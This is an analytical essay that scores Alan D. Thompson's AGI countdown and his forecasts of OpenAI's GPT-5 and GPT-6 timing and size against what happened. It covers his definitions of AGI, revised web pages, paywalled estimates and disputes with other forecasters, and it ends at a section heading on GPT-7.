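# Alan D. Thompson's predictions of AGI and superintelligence, and how they turned out

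## Who Thompson is, what he means by AGI, and how his predictions can be scored

Alan D. Thompson is an Australian AI commentator who runs the website LifeArchitect.ai and writes a newsletter, The Memo. He publishes a percentage countdown to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the all-round abilities of a person. He also estimates when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, will train and release its models. In addition, he keeps a list of 50 events he expects from artificial superintelligence (ASI), a machine at the level of human experts or beyond.

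Thompson came to AI from work on gifted children. He has a degree in computer science and psychology, and he chaired the gifted families committee of Mensa International, the society for people with high IQ scores. He writes in *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* (2020–2026) that he wrote simple chatbots in the early 1990s and returned to the field in 2020, when OpenAI launched GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. In 2021 he connected GPT-3 to a talking avatar called Leta and made 67 videos with it. His most widely useful product is probably the Models Table, a free database that now lists more than 1,000 language models.

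At the top of his countdown page, Thompson claims that his work guides "official AI policy" for Microsoft, Harvard, MIT, the UN and the G7. The G7 claim can be checked against a report that a panel of eight experts wrote for the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors in December 2024, Videgaray, Aghion and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and Economic and Financial Policymaking* (2024). On page 20, in a passage on whether a few firms might come to control training data, the report credits "Thompson (2024)" with an estimate that future models may use synthetic data (text that AI systems generate) for up to 70% of their training needs. The cited work, number 104 of 113 in the reference list, is Thompson's *A Comprehensive Analysis of Datasets Likely Used to Train GPT-5* (2024). It is 27 pages long, and according to its acknowledgments, he finished the draft "in a single night".

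The citation is real, but it covers only one number about data, and the report's recommendations aren't binding. The panel also didn't adopt his views on AGI. Videgaray and colleagues wrote in a footnote that general-purpose household robots "are not imminent", and AGI arrived within three to five years in only the fastest of their three scenarios.

The other claims look similar. Thompson (2025), in *Technical highlights*, lists the documents behind them: the Microsoft citation, for example, is in a paper on detecting errors in clinical notes. A speaker biography, Northern Territory Government's *Dr Alan D Thompson*, has his work featuring in a US government report on AI in 2023. The document in question is a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which is a private non-profit. (The biography repeats Thompson's own wording, so the government page it sits on adds no independent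 confirmation.)

Thompson says The Memo has more than 10,000 readers. Reletter's newsletter directory entry, *The Memo by LifeArchitect.ai*, lists "hundreds of paid subscribers" after 169 issues. Both can be true if most readers are on the free tier, but Thompson would then be exaggerating when he calls them "clients" on the countdown page. His own descriptions of his record therefore need checking, although this has no bearing on whether his forecasts came true.

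### Two definitions of AGI

Thompson defines AGI as "a machine that performs at the level of an average (median) human" and superintelligence (ASI) as one that "performs at the level of an expert human in practically any field".

He then adds a "slightly stricter" definition of AGI, which requires the machine to understand the world "as well as—or better than—any human, in practically every field" and to be able to act on it through a body. He summarizes this as a machine "as good or better than a human in every aspect".

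The stricter definition changes the comparison from the median human to any human, as well as adding the body, which Thompson presents as the addition. That's a much bigger change than "slightly" suggests. Taken literally, matching any human in a field means matching the best one, so the machine would have to be as good as the best living mathematician at mathematics, the best living surgeon at surgery, and so on through practically every field. Since no expert is better than the best person in the field, a machine that met this definition of AGI would already meet Thompson's definition of ASI, and would also have a body. AGI would then arrive with superintelligence or after it, which can't be what he intends, since he treats ASI as the later stage.

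In a December 2023 entry on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Thompson gives the average human score as 34.5% and labels it AGI, and gives the expert score as 89.8% and labels it ASI.

"Any human" can also be read less strictly, as any ordinary person one might pick, and the short version's "a human" allows that reading. Thompson has also defended the median standard in public. *A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, set the bar at a highly proficient, well-educated person. Thompson replied that "AGI has always been about median capabilities", that expert-level performance belongs to ASI, and that the new definition moved the goalposts. Taken literally, his own stricter definition sets a higher bar than the one he objected to. The choice of definition affects the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues put the 2023 model GPT-4 at 27% of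 the way to AGI, while Thompson's countdown had it at 48%.

The median human is the fair standard for judging Thompson's AGI predictions. He has explicitly argued for it, and the physical milestones in his countdown, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar house, are things ordinary people do.

Even this standard is loose, however. Thompson describes the median human of 2024–2026 as a 30-year-old woman from India who speaks two languages, has an IQ of about 100, and can assemble IKEA furniture but can't build a house. He then marks her abilities off one at a time. Matching the median on every ability separately is harder than matching a typical person, because hardly anyone is average or better at everything. If ten abilities were unrelated to each other, only one person in 1,024 would reach the median on all ten. (Real abilities go together to some extent, so the true share would be higher.)

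Thompson has made the standard easier in another respect. His definition refers to "a machine", but in a September 2026 entry on the countdown page he wrote that no single platform has to do everything and that "demonstrated capability across systems is sufficient". Under that rule, a language model from one company and a robot from another can jointly reach the level of a median human, even if nobody has combined them.

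His tick marks don't reliably show which abilities machines have reached, either. For 2026 he ticks both furniture assembly and the ability to feel temperature and texture, but in entries from November 2026 on the same page, he treats both as unfinished.

### Why he requires a body

Thompson holds that AGI must include physical abilities, although many people use the term for something that works entirely through a screen. He acknowledges that some approaches to AGI leave out robotics, but in his reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, who had deliberately excluded physical abilities, he called the omission a "fundamental misunderstanding".

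Thompson answers at length a reader's objection that a body has nothing to do with intelligence. The reader pointed to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who lost the use of nearly all his muscles to ALS. Nobody thinks Hawking became less intelligent as his body failed, the reader argued, and a cure would not have made him more intelligent. Putting GPT-4 into a robot would likewise make it more useful but no smarter.

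Thompson makes three replies:

- Intelligence, on one common definition, includes the ability to deal with new or trying situations. Some of those are physical, and a machine with no body couldn't deal with them.
- Hawking had more than two decades of full use of his body before the disease took hold. Thompson doubts that he could have made his discoveries without ever having fallen over, held a pen or played with a ball.
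- The major IQ tests for people under 18 include handling physical objects such as blocks.

The second reply is the most interesting, but it concerns how a mind develops. It might show that a machine needs physical experience, or good records of people's physical experience, at some point in its training, but not that it needs a body when it is tested. Hawking at 60 could not have made a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Thompson's replies don't make clear why this inability should count against a machine but not against Hawking.

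The third reply is weaker. Blocks in a children's test are mostly a way to measure reasoning, and psychologists also measure it with tests that involve no physical objects. One is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of printed patterns to complete, which Thompson himself has used to test GPT-3.5.

The first reply comes closest to what seems to be the real reason, that Thompson's standard is the median human, who can do physical things. The Hawking objection is probably right about intelligence, but embodiment belongs in a description of what an average person can do, and Thompson is entitled to define his own target.

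The requirement also affects scoring, because anyone can watch some parts of the target on video, and announcements about software don't settle his forecasts. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Axios ran the headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By Thompson's definition, that model alone wasn't AGI, and he left his countdown unchanged.

### What counts as a prediction

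We can score one of Thompson's forecasts only if he made it before the event, named a date or some other limit, and predicted something outsiders can observe, such as a product release.

A forecast with all three is right if the event happened within the limit and wrong if the limit passed without it. If the limit is still ahead, the forecast is open. Thompson's *GPT-7*, for instance, predicts that OpenAI will release that model in 2027. A statement that lacks any one of the three cannot be scored, so it counts neither for nor against him. The countdown's percentages, for example, cannot be scored because no observation could distinguish a world that is 94% of the way to AGI from one that is 97% of the way.

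Some forecasts come true but provide little information, usually because they set only an earliest date. Thompson's *GPT-5* records that on 8 March 2024 he expected OpenAI to release GPT-5 to the public after the US elections that November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) is dated 7 August 2025, nine months after the elections, so he was right. He would have been equally right if OpenAI had released the model in 2030, and wrong only if it had done so within the next eight months. The forecast provided some information, since it contradicted rumours circulating that month of a mid-2024 release, but much less than a forecast with a latest date would have.

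### Pages that change and estimates for sale

Thompson keeps most of his forecasts on reference pages that he revises in place, which works well for a reference site but makes the pages a poor record of what he predicted.

In October 2024 Thompson logged a delivery of Nvidia hardware to OpenAI as being for "GPT-6 (2025)", in an entry dated 8 October. In Thompson's *GPT-6* (2026) the entry has the same date and nearly the same wording, but the label is now "GPT-6 (2026)". He made the same change in his commentary on the delivery in *GPT-5*. Axios confirms that GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, so anyone who reads only the current pages would conclude that Thompson had the year right almost two years ahead, when his original entry wrongly gave 2025.

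Thompson may have updated the label everywhere without thinking of it as a forecast, since "GPT-6 (2026)" is also the title of the page in the site's menu. He does flag some of his changes. For example, the countdown page's entry about GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, has a note marking it as amended. But whatever the reason for the change, readers can't assume that an entry's text is as old as the date beside it.

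The summary boxes at the top of his model pages are even harder to use, because their fields have no dates. The GPT-5 page once gave Thompson's estimate of the model's size as about 300 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It now gives a range of 300 billion to 3 trillion, with no note of the change beside it. The only reliable evidence of what he predicted is a copy of the page saved before the event.

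The other obstacle is that Thompson now charges for some of his estimates. In *GPT-6*, the fields for parameter count, dataset size and training time contain only the words "Available to Institutional clients", although the older version had public entries in all three. *GPT-7* has the same notice in those fields, so its size estimates were never free. The paid product is *Models Table Pro (Institutional subscription)*, a commercial edition of his free database with additional private data on computing power, scaling and the economics of training. The Memo is also partly paywalled, at a price Thompson gave in 2025 as US$70 a month.

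Thompson's clients may be able to judge the estimates he sells them, but outsiders can't. If he later publishes an estimate that only subscribers could see at the time, it shouldn't count in his favour without a dated copy. Even then it should be treated with caution, because he can choose to publish only the ones that turned out to be accurate.

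## The countdown to AGI and the dates drawn from it

Thompson's countdown, on the page *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, is a log of events from the earliest research on neural networks to November 2026. It is free to read and, unlike his model pages, has a visible history. For each entry, Thompson picks an event, usually a new model or robot, and writes a short justification. He then sets a percentage, or labels the entry "INFO" if he thinks the event is worth recording but doesn't want to give a figure. He has never published a formula or any weights for different abilities.

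| Date | Reading | Event Thompson logged at that reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nov 2020 | 30% | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Mar 2023 | 48% | OpenAI's GPT-4 |
| Dec 2023 | 64% | FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that used a language model to find new results in mathematics |
| Dec 2024 | 88% | OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers |
| Apr 2025 | 94% | NEO, a humanoid robot from the company 1X, acting autonomously in a home |
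| Nov 2025 | 96% | Nested Learning, a Google DeepMind design for models that keep learning after training |
| Jan 2026 | 97% | A plan by Google and Boston Dynamics to run the Atlas robot on Gemini models |
| Jul 2026 | 98% | Gemini Robotics 2, Google DeepMind's model for controlling whole humanoids |
| Sep 2026 | 99% | A robot making coffee in an unfamiliar house |

The countdown was still at 99% in November 2026.

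Thompson doesn't seem to have changed his old percentages. Every percentage in a March 2025 copy of *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* matches the current page. The figures in his half-yearly reports also match. He gave 64% for December 2023 and 74% for June 2024 in *The sky is quickening* (2024), 88% in *The sky is steadfast* (2024), 94% in *The sky is delivering* (2025) and 96% in *The sky is supernatural* (2025). But he has edited the entries around the percentages. Since March 2025 he has added an entry about a smell sensor, which he dated December 2024, and deleted a November 2023 entry in which he called the rumours about Q*, a secret OpenAI project, probably a red herring.

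Thompson published these percentages at the time, but it's much less clear what they measure. He added eight points for Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that could play Atari games and stack blocks, and four for OpenAI's video generator Sora. In January 2026 he added a point because Google and Boston Dynamics said they aimed to combine their technologies. Four months later he added nothing when the company Genesis AI showed a robot model cooking a dish in more than 20 steps, including cracking an egg with one hand.

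His treatment of expert-level feats also changed. In July 2024 he added a point when DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When OpenAI and Google reached gold a year later, he added nothing. He explained in another entry that month that he was waiting for "further average human-like capabilities" before raising the countdown. That's a sensible rule for a countdown to the median human, but he hadn't applied it in 2024, when he added nine points for OpenAI's o1 and o3, largely because of their scores on hard science, maths and programming tests.

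### The milestones he set in advance

Thompson tied three points on the scale to specific milestones. Around 50%, models would be helpful, honest and harmless, with a focus on truthfulness. Around 60%, a language model would control a robot that could move and handle things on its own. Around 80%, a machine would pass Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test by walking into an unfamiliar house, finding what it needed and making a cup of coffee.

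The countdown reached 50% in June 2023 with a Harvard technique for steering models towards truthful answers, which fits the milestone. But the problem was still far from solved in February 2025, when the countdown was at 90% and Thompson logged a hallucination rate of 19% for GPT-4.5 on a test designed to provoke false answers.

At 60% the fit is worse. Thompson wrote in March 2023 that the countdown "requires physical embodiment to get to 60%". It went from 56% to 61% that December because Google's Gemini Ultra, which had no body, scored 90% on the MMLU exam and could handle images and sound. (Thompson had already logged several robots connected to language models, so he may have considered the requirement met.)

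The coffee test is the clearest case, because Thompson has announced a pass twice. In September 2024, citing behind-the-scenes videos, he wrote that 1X's NEO had walked into an unfamiliar house and made filter coffee. He put a question mark after the part about finding the tools and logged the claim as an INFO entry, so the supposed 80% milestone left the countdown at 76%. Later that month he raised it to 81% because of o1's test scores.

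But Thompson marks coffee-making as failed for both 2024 and 2025 in his table of median human abilities, and he announced the test again in September 2026, at 99%. These accounts can't all be right. If NEO passed in 2024, the table is wrong and the second announcement was no milestone. If a robot first passed in 2026, the countdown was above 80% for two years before the condition for 80% was met. The second version seems more likely, given the question mark and the table, but he has left the 2024 entry in place.

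Similarly, Thompson ticks furniture assembly for 2026, although he treats it as unfinished in his log. He wrote in July 2026 that "the IKEA test remains open", because Gemini Robotics 2 could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36% of the time. The model tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and picked objects up from the floor in 46%.

Those figures come from the entry in which Thompson raised the countdown to 98%. An ordinary person ties a rubbish bag nearly every time, so 98% can't mean that machines could do nearly everything a median human can do with similar reliability. It could mean that he gives physical tasks little weight in the total, but he hasn't said how much.

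### Why the countdown slowed down

The countdown rose by 24 points between December 2023 and December 2024, or two points a month. At that rate, the remaining 12 points would have taken six months, and AGI would have arrived around June 2025. Instead, the next 11 points took about 21 months, so the countdown moved at roughly a quarter of its earlier speed. Most of the slowdown came after April 2025, when the countdown gained only five points in 17 months, compared with six in the previous four months.

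AI progress as a whole didn't slow down to match, but the kind of event that earned points changed. Of the 24 points in 2024, only two came from robots, one for a humanoid that could talk and hand over objects and one for a robot dog that balanced on a yoga ball. Nearly all the rest came from software. Of the 11 points since then, at least eight came from robots or the models that control them. Few points were left for software because the scale ends at the median human, and the remaining physical abilities were harder.

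In the December readings, the distance left to 100% shrank to a third of its size each year, from 36 points in 2023 to 12 in 2024 and 4 in 2025. By November 2026 it was 1, close to what the pattern would give. A quantity that keeps shrinking this way never reaches zero. Four whole numbers chosen by one person are too little evidence to call this a law, and Thompson can declare 100% whenever he thinks machines have reached AGI. But the pattern does explain why a straight line drawn through the fast years would give a date that was too early.

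### The four dates that readers worked out

Several readers did something similar in 2023, and Thompson published their results on the countdown page under the heading "AGI dates predicted based on this table".

| Made in | By | Method | Date for 100% | Countdown at that date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jun 2023 | Dennis Xiloj | Gave the figures to GPT-4 | 18 Jul 2025 | 94% |
| Jul 2023 | "BeginningInfluence55" | Polynomial regression (fitting a curve to the figures) | Oct 2026 | 99% |
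| Oct 2023 | "SecretMan" | Chart of the figures | Jul 2026 | 97–98% |
| Dec 2023 | Dennis Xiloj | Gave the updated figures to GPT-4 | 26 Jan 2025 | 88% |

(The July 2026 reading is a range because the countdown moved during the month. The header of the 16 July edition of Thompson's *The Memo* (2026) still had 97%.)

All four dates passed without the countdown reaching 100%. Xiloj's second estimate used six more months of data than his first but missed by more, because the countdown had jumped from about 50% to 64% in between and GPT-4 brought his estimated date forward by almost six months.

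These misses don't count against Thompson, because readers chose the methods and he thanked them without adopting any of the dates. He also shouldn't be credited with a near miss for October 2026. The countdown was at 99% by then, but he set that figure himself, so it isn't an independent check on the date.

### Whether Thompson gave a date himself

None of Thompson's half-yearly reports from June 2024 to June 2026 gives a calendar date for AGI. The closest is a passage from December 2024, in which he expected 2025 to bring more agents, more humanoids and more innovation. He wrote, "These advances will reveal artificial general intelligence", and expected superintelligence to follow closely.

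The natural reading is that AGI would be apparent by the end of 2025. If so, the forecast was wrong by Thompson's own measure, since a year later he had the countdown at 96%. It could be argued that "reveal" sets no deadline, because the advances of 2025 might be recognized as decisive only later, but then the forecast would be impossible to score. Another defense is that, as Thompson wrote in December 2025, many experts thought "cognitive AGI" had already arrived. But cognitive AGI leaves out the body, which Thompson insists on, and he had listed humanoids among the advances.

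He also gave a condition for AGI in a February 2025 note on Meta's plans for humanoid robots. He wrote that the countdown would hit 100% as soon as "this kind of combination" of multimodal models (ones that handle images and sound as well as text) and humanoid bodies "comes to life". By June 2026 he was reporting in *The sky is massive* (2026) that every major humanoid platform ran on a language model or a close relative of one. "Comes to life" is too vague for a firm score, but on a plain reading the condition had been met while the countdown was still at 97%.

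Thompson would probably reply to all this that he isn't a forecaster. In June 2025 he wrote, "I generally don't do predictions", adding that he gives people a view of patterns and curves. This is a reasonable defence of the countdown itself, which is mostly a log of progress and so needn't include an arrival date.

It's a poor defence of everything around the log. Just below that remark, Thompson listed eight things "we will be seeing", such as AI writing 100% of large companies' code and making 100% of healthcare diagnoses, but gave no date for any of them. He is also quick to judge other people's predictions. In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao said that AI wouldn't succeed at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. When it did, four weeks later, Thompson logged the mistake as showing how hard humans find it to grasp exponential growth. Anyone could see within a month that Tao was wrong,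 because he had named the event and the year.

### The dispute with Hendrycks and colleagues

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, also measures progress toward AGI as a percentage. They test a single model on a range of separate cognitive abilities and add up the scores. The gap between their figures and Thompson's persisted after GPT-4. They gave GPT-5 58%, while Thompson gave o3, which he treats as comparable, 88%.

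Some of the gap comes from the higher standard that Thompson objected to, and some from what each side counts. Hendrycks and colleagues credit a model only with what it can do itself, whereas Thompson's figure reflects everything he has logged by that point, including other companies' robots.

Thompson's complaint that Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities doesn't help his case. GPT-5 has no body, so if they had reserved a fifth of the marks for physical tasks, it would have earned none of those marks and its score would have fallen from 58% to about 46%, even further from Thompson's figure.

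Thompson also objects to Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the account of human intelligence behind the paper's list of abilities. He calls it highly controversial and points out that one of the paper's authors, the psychologist Kevin McGrew, has described general intelligence as "a statistical artifact". Psychologists do disagree about whether a single general ability explains why people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, but a list of abilities can be a useful checklist for machines whichever side is right. Thompson's own table includes IQ and working memory, and he supports requiring a body by citing the Stanford-Binet test, which is built on CHC theory.

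Thompson's last objection is that including some of the authors, particularly "a long-time AI critic from NYU", gives the paper an intellectually dishonest bias. This is irrelevant to whether the scores are right, and it's hard to reconcile with the record of the lead author, Hendrycks, who created MMLU, the exam behind the countdown's five-point rise in December 2023. A year later, Thompson quoted him approvingly for saying that o1 had "destroyed the most popular reasoning benchmarks".

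A month after accusing the paper of moving the goalposts, Thompson started logging progress on "adaptive learning", the ability to keep learning after training, as a separate category. The phrase does not appear in the March 2025 copy of his page, but by April 2026 he was calling a breakthrough in it "required to push the AGI countdown further". The requirement is fair, because an ordinary person can learn a new job. It also brings him closer to the position of Hendrycks and colleagues, who had singled out long-term memory as a weakness of current models.

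### Other people's declarations and dates

Throughout Thompson's countdown, people have said that AGI already exists. In November 2020, when the countdown was at 30%, Thompson logged the AI researcher Connor Leahy's opinion that GPT-3 was already AGI. In October 2023, when it was at about 55%, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president, said that AGI was "already here".

Declarations that AGI had arrived became more frequent in 2026. In January the novelist Robin Sloan wrote "AGI is here!" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mark Gubrud, the physicist who coined the term "AGI", said on 23 March that "we have achieved AGI". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, said the same a day later. Thompson logged Gubrud's and Huang's statements as INFO entries and left the countdown at 97%.

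Thompson really is conservative compared with these people, but they disagree mostly about what counts as AGI. Sloan argued that earlier AI systems each had one purpose, while language models turned out to be general. A robot's success rate with light bulbs has no bearing on that argument. Thompson could accept everything Sloan says about language models and still put the countdown below 100%.

Thompson's own wording has been less careful than his log. In a June 2026 report, he wrote that many experts, including the one who coined the term, "have now acknowledged that we have already achieved AGI", where "acknowledged" implies that they are right. He also left the countdown's percentage out of that report's text, although he had given it in each of the previous four reports.

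In January 2025, when Thompson's countdown was at 88%, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis thought AGI was "probably 3–5 years away", according to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*. That range runs from January 2028 to January 2030, so his forecast could still prove right, while the year in which Thompson expected AGI to be revealed has passed.

Hassabis's forecast will be wrong if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of January 2030, but Thompson's countdown could stay at 99% for another decade without contradicting anything he has written about it.

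## Forecasts of when GPT-5 and GPT-6 would arrive and how large they would be

Thompson's forecasts of OpenAI's model releases are easier to score than his countdown because release dates are public. OpenAI reveals less about when it trains its models and very little about their size, so most of his size estimates can't be scored. The dates he predicted were usually too early, often by about a year.

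### GPT-5's training and release

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Congress under oath that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. Thompson based his timetable on that statement. In a note under the date 24 November 2023, just after the six months ended, he estimated that GPT-5 would be in training from December 2023 to April 2024.

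On 8 March 2024, Thompson calculated that GPT-5 would finish training a week later, on Friday 15 March. He counted six months from Altman's testimony to 16 November 2023, inferred that GPT-5 "should have started training before Dec/2023", and allowed 120 days for training. He expected OpenAI to release the model to the public after the November 2024 US elections.

The start date is the weak step in Thompson's reasoning. Altman had said only that OpenAI didn't plan to start within six months, which made mid-November the earliest likely start. Thompson treated it as the actual start date.

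On 28 May 2024, ten weeks after Thompson had expected GPT-5's training to finish, OpenAI announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model". Thompson now dates the training to January–April 2025, about a year later than he first forecast. Those dates are his own, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed them. But he also says the model's training data runs to September 2024, so training couldn't have finished that March. His forecast that training would take 120 days looks about right, since January to April is up to four months.

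Thompson was still closer than some of the people he quoted. In February 2023, analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley thought GPT-5 was already in training. A month later, the entrepreneur Siqi Chen said he had heard that training would finish that December. Thompson correctly believed Altman over these rumours.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, which fit Thompson's forecast, although he had set only an earliest date. His reasoning was wrong, because he expected OpenAI to hold back a finished model for about eight months, and OpenAI had no finished GPT-5 during that time.

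Thompson did give a latest date elsewhere. In October 2024, ten weeks before the year ended, the timeline at the bottom of his GPT-6 page still listed GPT-5 under 2024. Together with the March forecast, that left a window of eight weeks, from the elections on 5 November to the end of December. GPT-5 came out seven months after that window closed, though Thompson may have forgotten to update the timeline.

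A month later, Thompson logged a forecast from Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Lee had just returned from Silicon Valley and said that GPT-5's training hadn't gone smoothly. He put the release at least six months away, in May 2025 or later. This was also only an earliest date, but it was much closer to the actual release date.

### The GPT-5 that became GPT-4.5

OpenAI changed which model it planned to call GPT-5, which complicates scoring the forecasts. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that the GPT-5 project was code-named Orion and had been under way for more than 18 months. A test of a new design in mid-2023 went slowly. OpenAI tried smaller runs in early 2024 and in May began a large one that it expected to last until November. By the time the researchers discovered that their data wasn't varied enough, they had spent too much to start again.

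In February 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5. GPT-5 would instead be a system combining several of the company's technologies, including the reasoning model o3. Thompson (2024) updated his GPT-4.5 page to record the model's release on 27 February 2025.

Thompson's forecasts were arguably about Orion, which is what "GPT-5" meant inside OpenAI at the time. Reading them that way makes his errors smaller but doesn't change which forecasts were right. OpenAI was still doing small preparatory runs on 15 March 2024, so the training forecast is still wrong. The release forecast is still right, but by less than four months. The 2024 date in his timeline is off by two months instead of seven.

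However, these verdicts depend partly on which model OpenAI chose to call "GPT-5". Altman said in autumn 2024 that OpenAI had once considered giving that name to o1, which came out on 12 September 2024, before the elections. If OpenAI had done so, Thompson's one correct forecast of GPT-5's release would have been wrong and his incorrect one right.

### How large GPT-5 would be

In May 2024 Microsoft compared GPT-3 to a shark, GPT-4 to an orca and the next model to a whale. Thompson wrote that he definitely didn't recommend overanalysing this, and then overanalysed it. With help from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus, he compared the three animals on four measures:

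| Measure | Orca relative to shark | Whale relative to shark | Implied size of GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Body weight | 10× | 300× | 52.5 trillion parameters |
| Brain weight | 112× | 156× | 27.3 trillion |
| Neurons | 110× | 2,000× | 350 trillion |
| Synapses (connections between neurons) | 100× | 1,000× | 175 trillion |

Thompson calculated only the body-weight figure in the last column. He estimated that GPT-4 had 1.76 trillion parameters, about ten times GPT-3's 175 billion. Body weight was the measure that matched this increase, so he multiplied 175 billion by 300 and got 52.5 trillion.

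One match is very little evidence that the next step will match too, and OpenAI had never confirmed GPT-4's size. The other measures, applied in the same way, give estimates from 27 to 350 trillion parameters. Thompson clearly meant the method as a joke, but he took the answer a bit more seriously, writing that 50 trillion parameters "certainly isn't out of the question" given the hardware that Nvidia and Microsoft had.

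Thompson's serious attempt at a forecast was his August 2024 report on GPT-5's training data. He used OpenAI's known partnerships to list more than 27 datasets, including news archives, court records, computer code and YouTube transcripts. They totaled about 500 trillion tokens, the word fragments used to measure training text. He estimated that more than 70 trillion would remain after cleaning. Only the version for paying subscribers includes his rough estimate of GPT-5's parameter count.

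The report may also explain the 70% figure for synthetic data that the G7's expert panel took from Thompson. In July 2024 he had logged a post by a developer known as Teknium, who wrote that OpenAI was using over 50 trillion synthetic tokens for GPT-5. Teknium said that his source was "not public". Fifty trillion is 71% of 70 trillion. If the percentage came from there, a number in a paper for G7 finance ministers was based on one social media post.

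After the release, Thompson estimated that GPT-5 was trained on about 114 trillion tokens and had about 300 billion parameters. He later widened the parameter estimate to between 300 billion and 3 trillion. OpenAI hasn't published either number, so his estimates can't be checked. It is also unclear what a single parameter count would refer to, because Towards AI's *TAI #165* describes GPT-5 as a fast model and a slower reasoning model, with a router that chooses between them.

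Thompson's token estimates are compatible with each other, because "more than 70 trillion" sets only a minimum, but his parameter estimates aren't. In October 2024, after OpenAI's finance chief said that the next model would be an order of magnitude bigger, Thompson calculated that this would mean 17.6 trillion parameters for a model that uses only some of them at a time, or about 3.5 trillion for one that uses all of them. The whale figure, which he no longer believes and may never have believed, is 175 times his first estimate after the release and more than 17 times the top of his current range.

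### What GPT-5 would be able to do

Thompson collected many predictions about GPT-5's abilities on his page about the model, but nearly all of them were other people's, and he adopted none of those. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, thought the coming models might pass a PhD student's qualifying exams. Bill Gates expected GPT-5 to be little better than GPT-4. Chen had heard that OpenAI expected GPT-5 to reach AGI.

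In May 2024, an Nvidia researcher suggested that GPT-4o was an early, partly trained version of GPT-5. Thompson replied that it was "best to wait for the next GPT-5 checkpoint" before judging the model's abilities and its effect on the countdown. This is his own clearest remark on his model pages, but it can't be scored because it isn't a forecast.

Thompson didn't log the release of GPT-5 in *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*. The countdown has no entries for August 2025, when the model came out, although he had given two entries to rumours about it in 2023. He first mentions the released model in a September 2025 entry, which quotes Google's claim that its new robotics model outperformed GPT-5. In July he had logged xAI's Grok 4 and explained why it didn't move the countdown, so he could have done the same for GPT-5.

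Other people had plenty to say about it:

- Towards AI called the reception mixed and the launch messy, but cited independent tests in which GPT-5's strongest version set a new state of the art.
- The research group METR measures how long a task AI models can complete. GPT-5 landed on METR's existing exponential trend, according to Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*.
- Evans (2025), in *17 August 2025*, saw steady, incremental improvement and no step change. He thought people were disappointed partly because OpenAI had called the model "5" and not something like "4.6".
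- Valle (2025), in *GPT-5 Has Had a Rocky Start but Remains an Extraordinary Achievement*, considered it OpenAI's most important upgrade since GPT-4.

Evans and Valle disagree less than it seems. OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in the two years after GPT-4, so GPT-5 could be a big improvement on GPT-4 and a small one on the best model already available.

The release of GPT-5 changed some forecasts of AGI. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged that progress that year had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster. It said there had been reasonable arguments for expecting a much bigger acceleration, and it now considered AGI before 2029 substantially less likely. Thompson's countdown has no arrival date, so he had no date to revise after the release.

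### GPT-6

In an October 2024 copy of his GPT-6 page, Thompson estimated that OpenAI would train the model from December 2024 to June 2025 and release it in 2025. He expected trillions of parameters, quadrillions of tokens and more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, at first only to selected organizations. A day later it was reaching ChatGPT's Business and Pro customers, according to *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026). Thompson's predicted release date was at least eight months too early, counting from the last day of 2025. OpenAI delayed Astra for extra safety testing, but Thompson's record of the training shows a pause of only two weeks.

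Thompson now puts the main phase of Astra's training at roughly January to July 2026, with both the start and the end 13 months later than he had forecast. Altman's statement in March 2026 that OpenAI was training a major new model in Texas fits the new dates. Thompson's forecast for GPT-5 was off by about the same amount, and in both cases he got the length of training about right.

A remark that Thompson logged on the same page in June 2024 was a better clue. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, had said that systems able to "truly take action" would need models on the scale of GPT-6 and were about two years away, which implied mid-2026.

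Thompson's hardware estimate was right. Axios reported that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that train AI models) at one site in Texas. His figure was only a minimum, but it was specific, and he gave it nearly two years ahead. He had also logged a story in which a Microsoft engineer said that putting more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in one state would bring down the power grid, a problem that evidently didn't stop OpenAI.

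The figure of quadrillions of tokens can't be checked, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of Astra's dataset. Two quadrillion tokens would be four times everything Thompson had found for GPT-5 before cleaning, so nearly all of the increase would probably have had to be synthetic data.

Thompson also made one forecast about what GPT-6 could do. He wrote "+ Real-time learning" next to the end date for its training data, which suggests a model that keeps learning after its training ends. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, promoted the model for computer use, software engineering and science. Thompson left his countdown unchanged because it still "awaits progress on adaptive learning", among other things. He later credited Astra with learning from one attempt to the next when it steered a real car around a test course, but he noted that this happened within a single chat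 and didn't change the model itself. On the natural reading, the forecast was wrong, and the same words now appear on his page for GPT-7.

### The change from 2025 to 2026, and GPT-7

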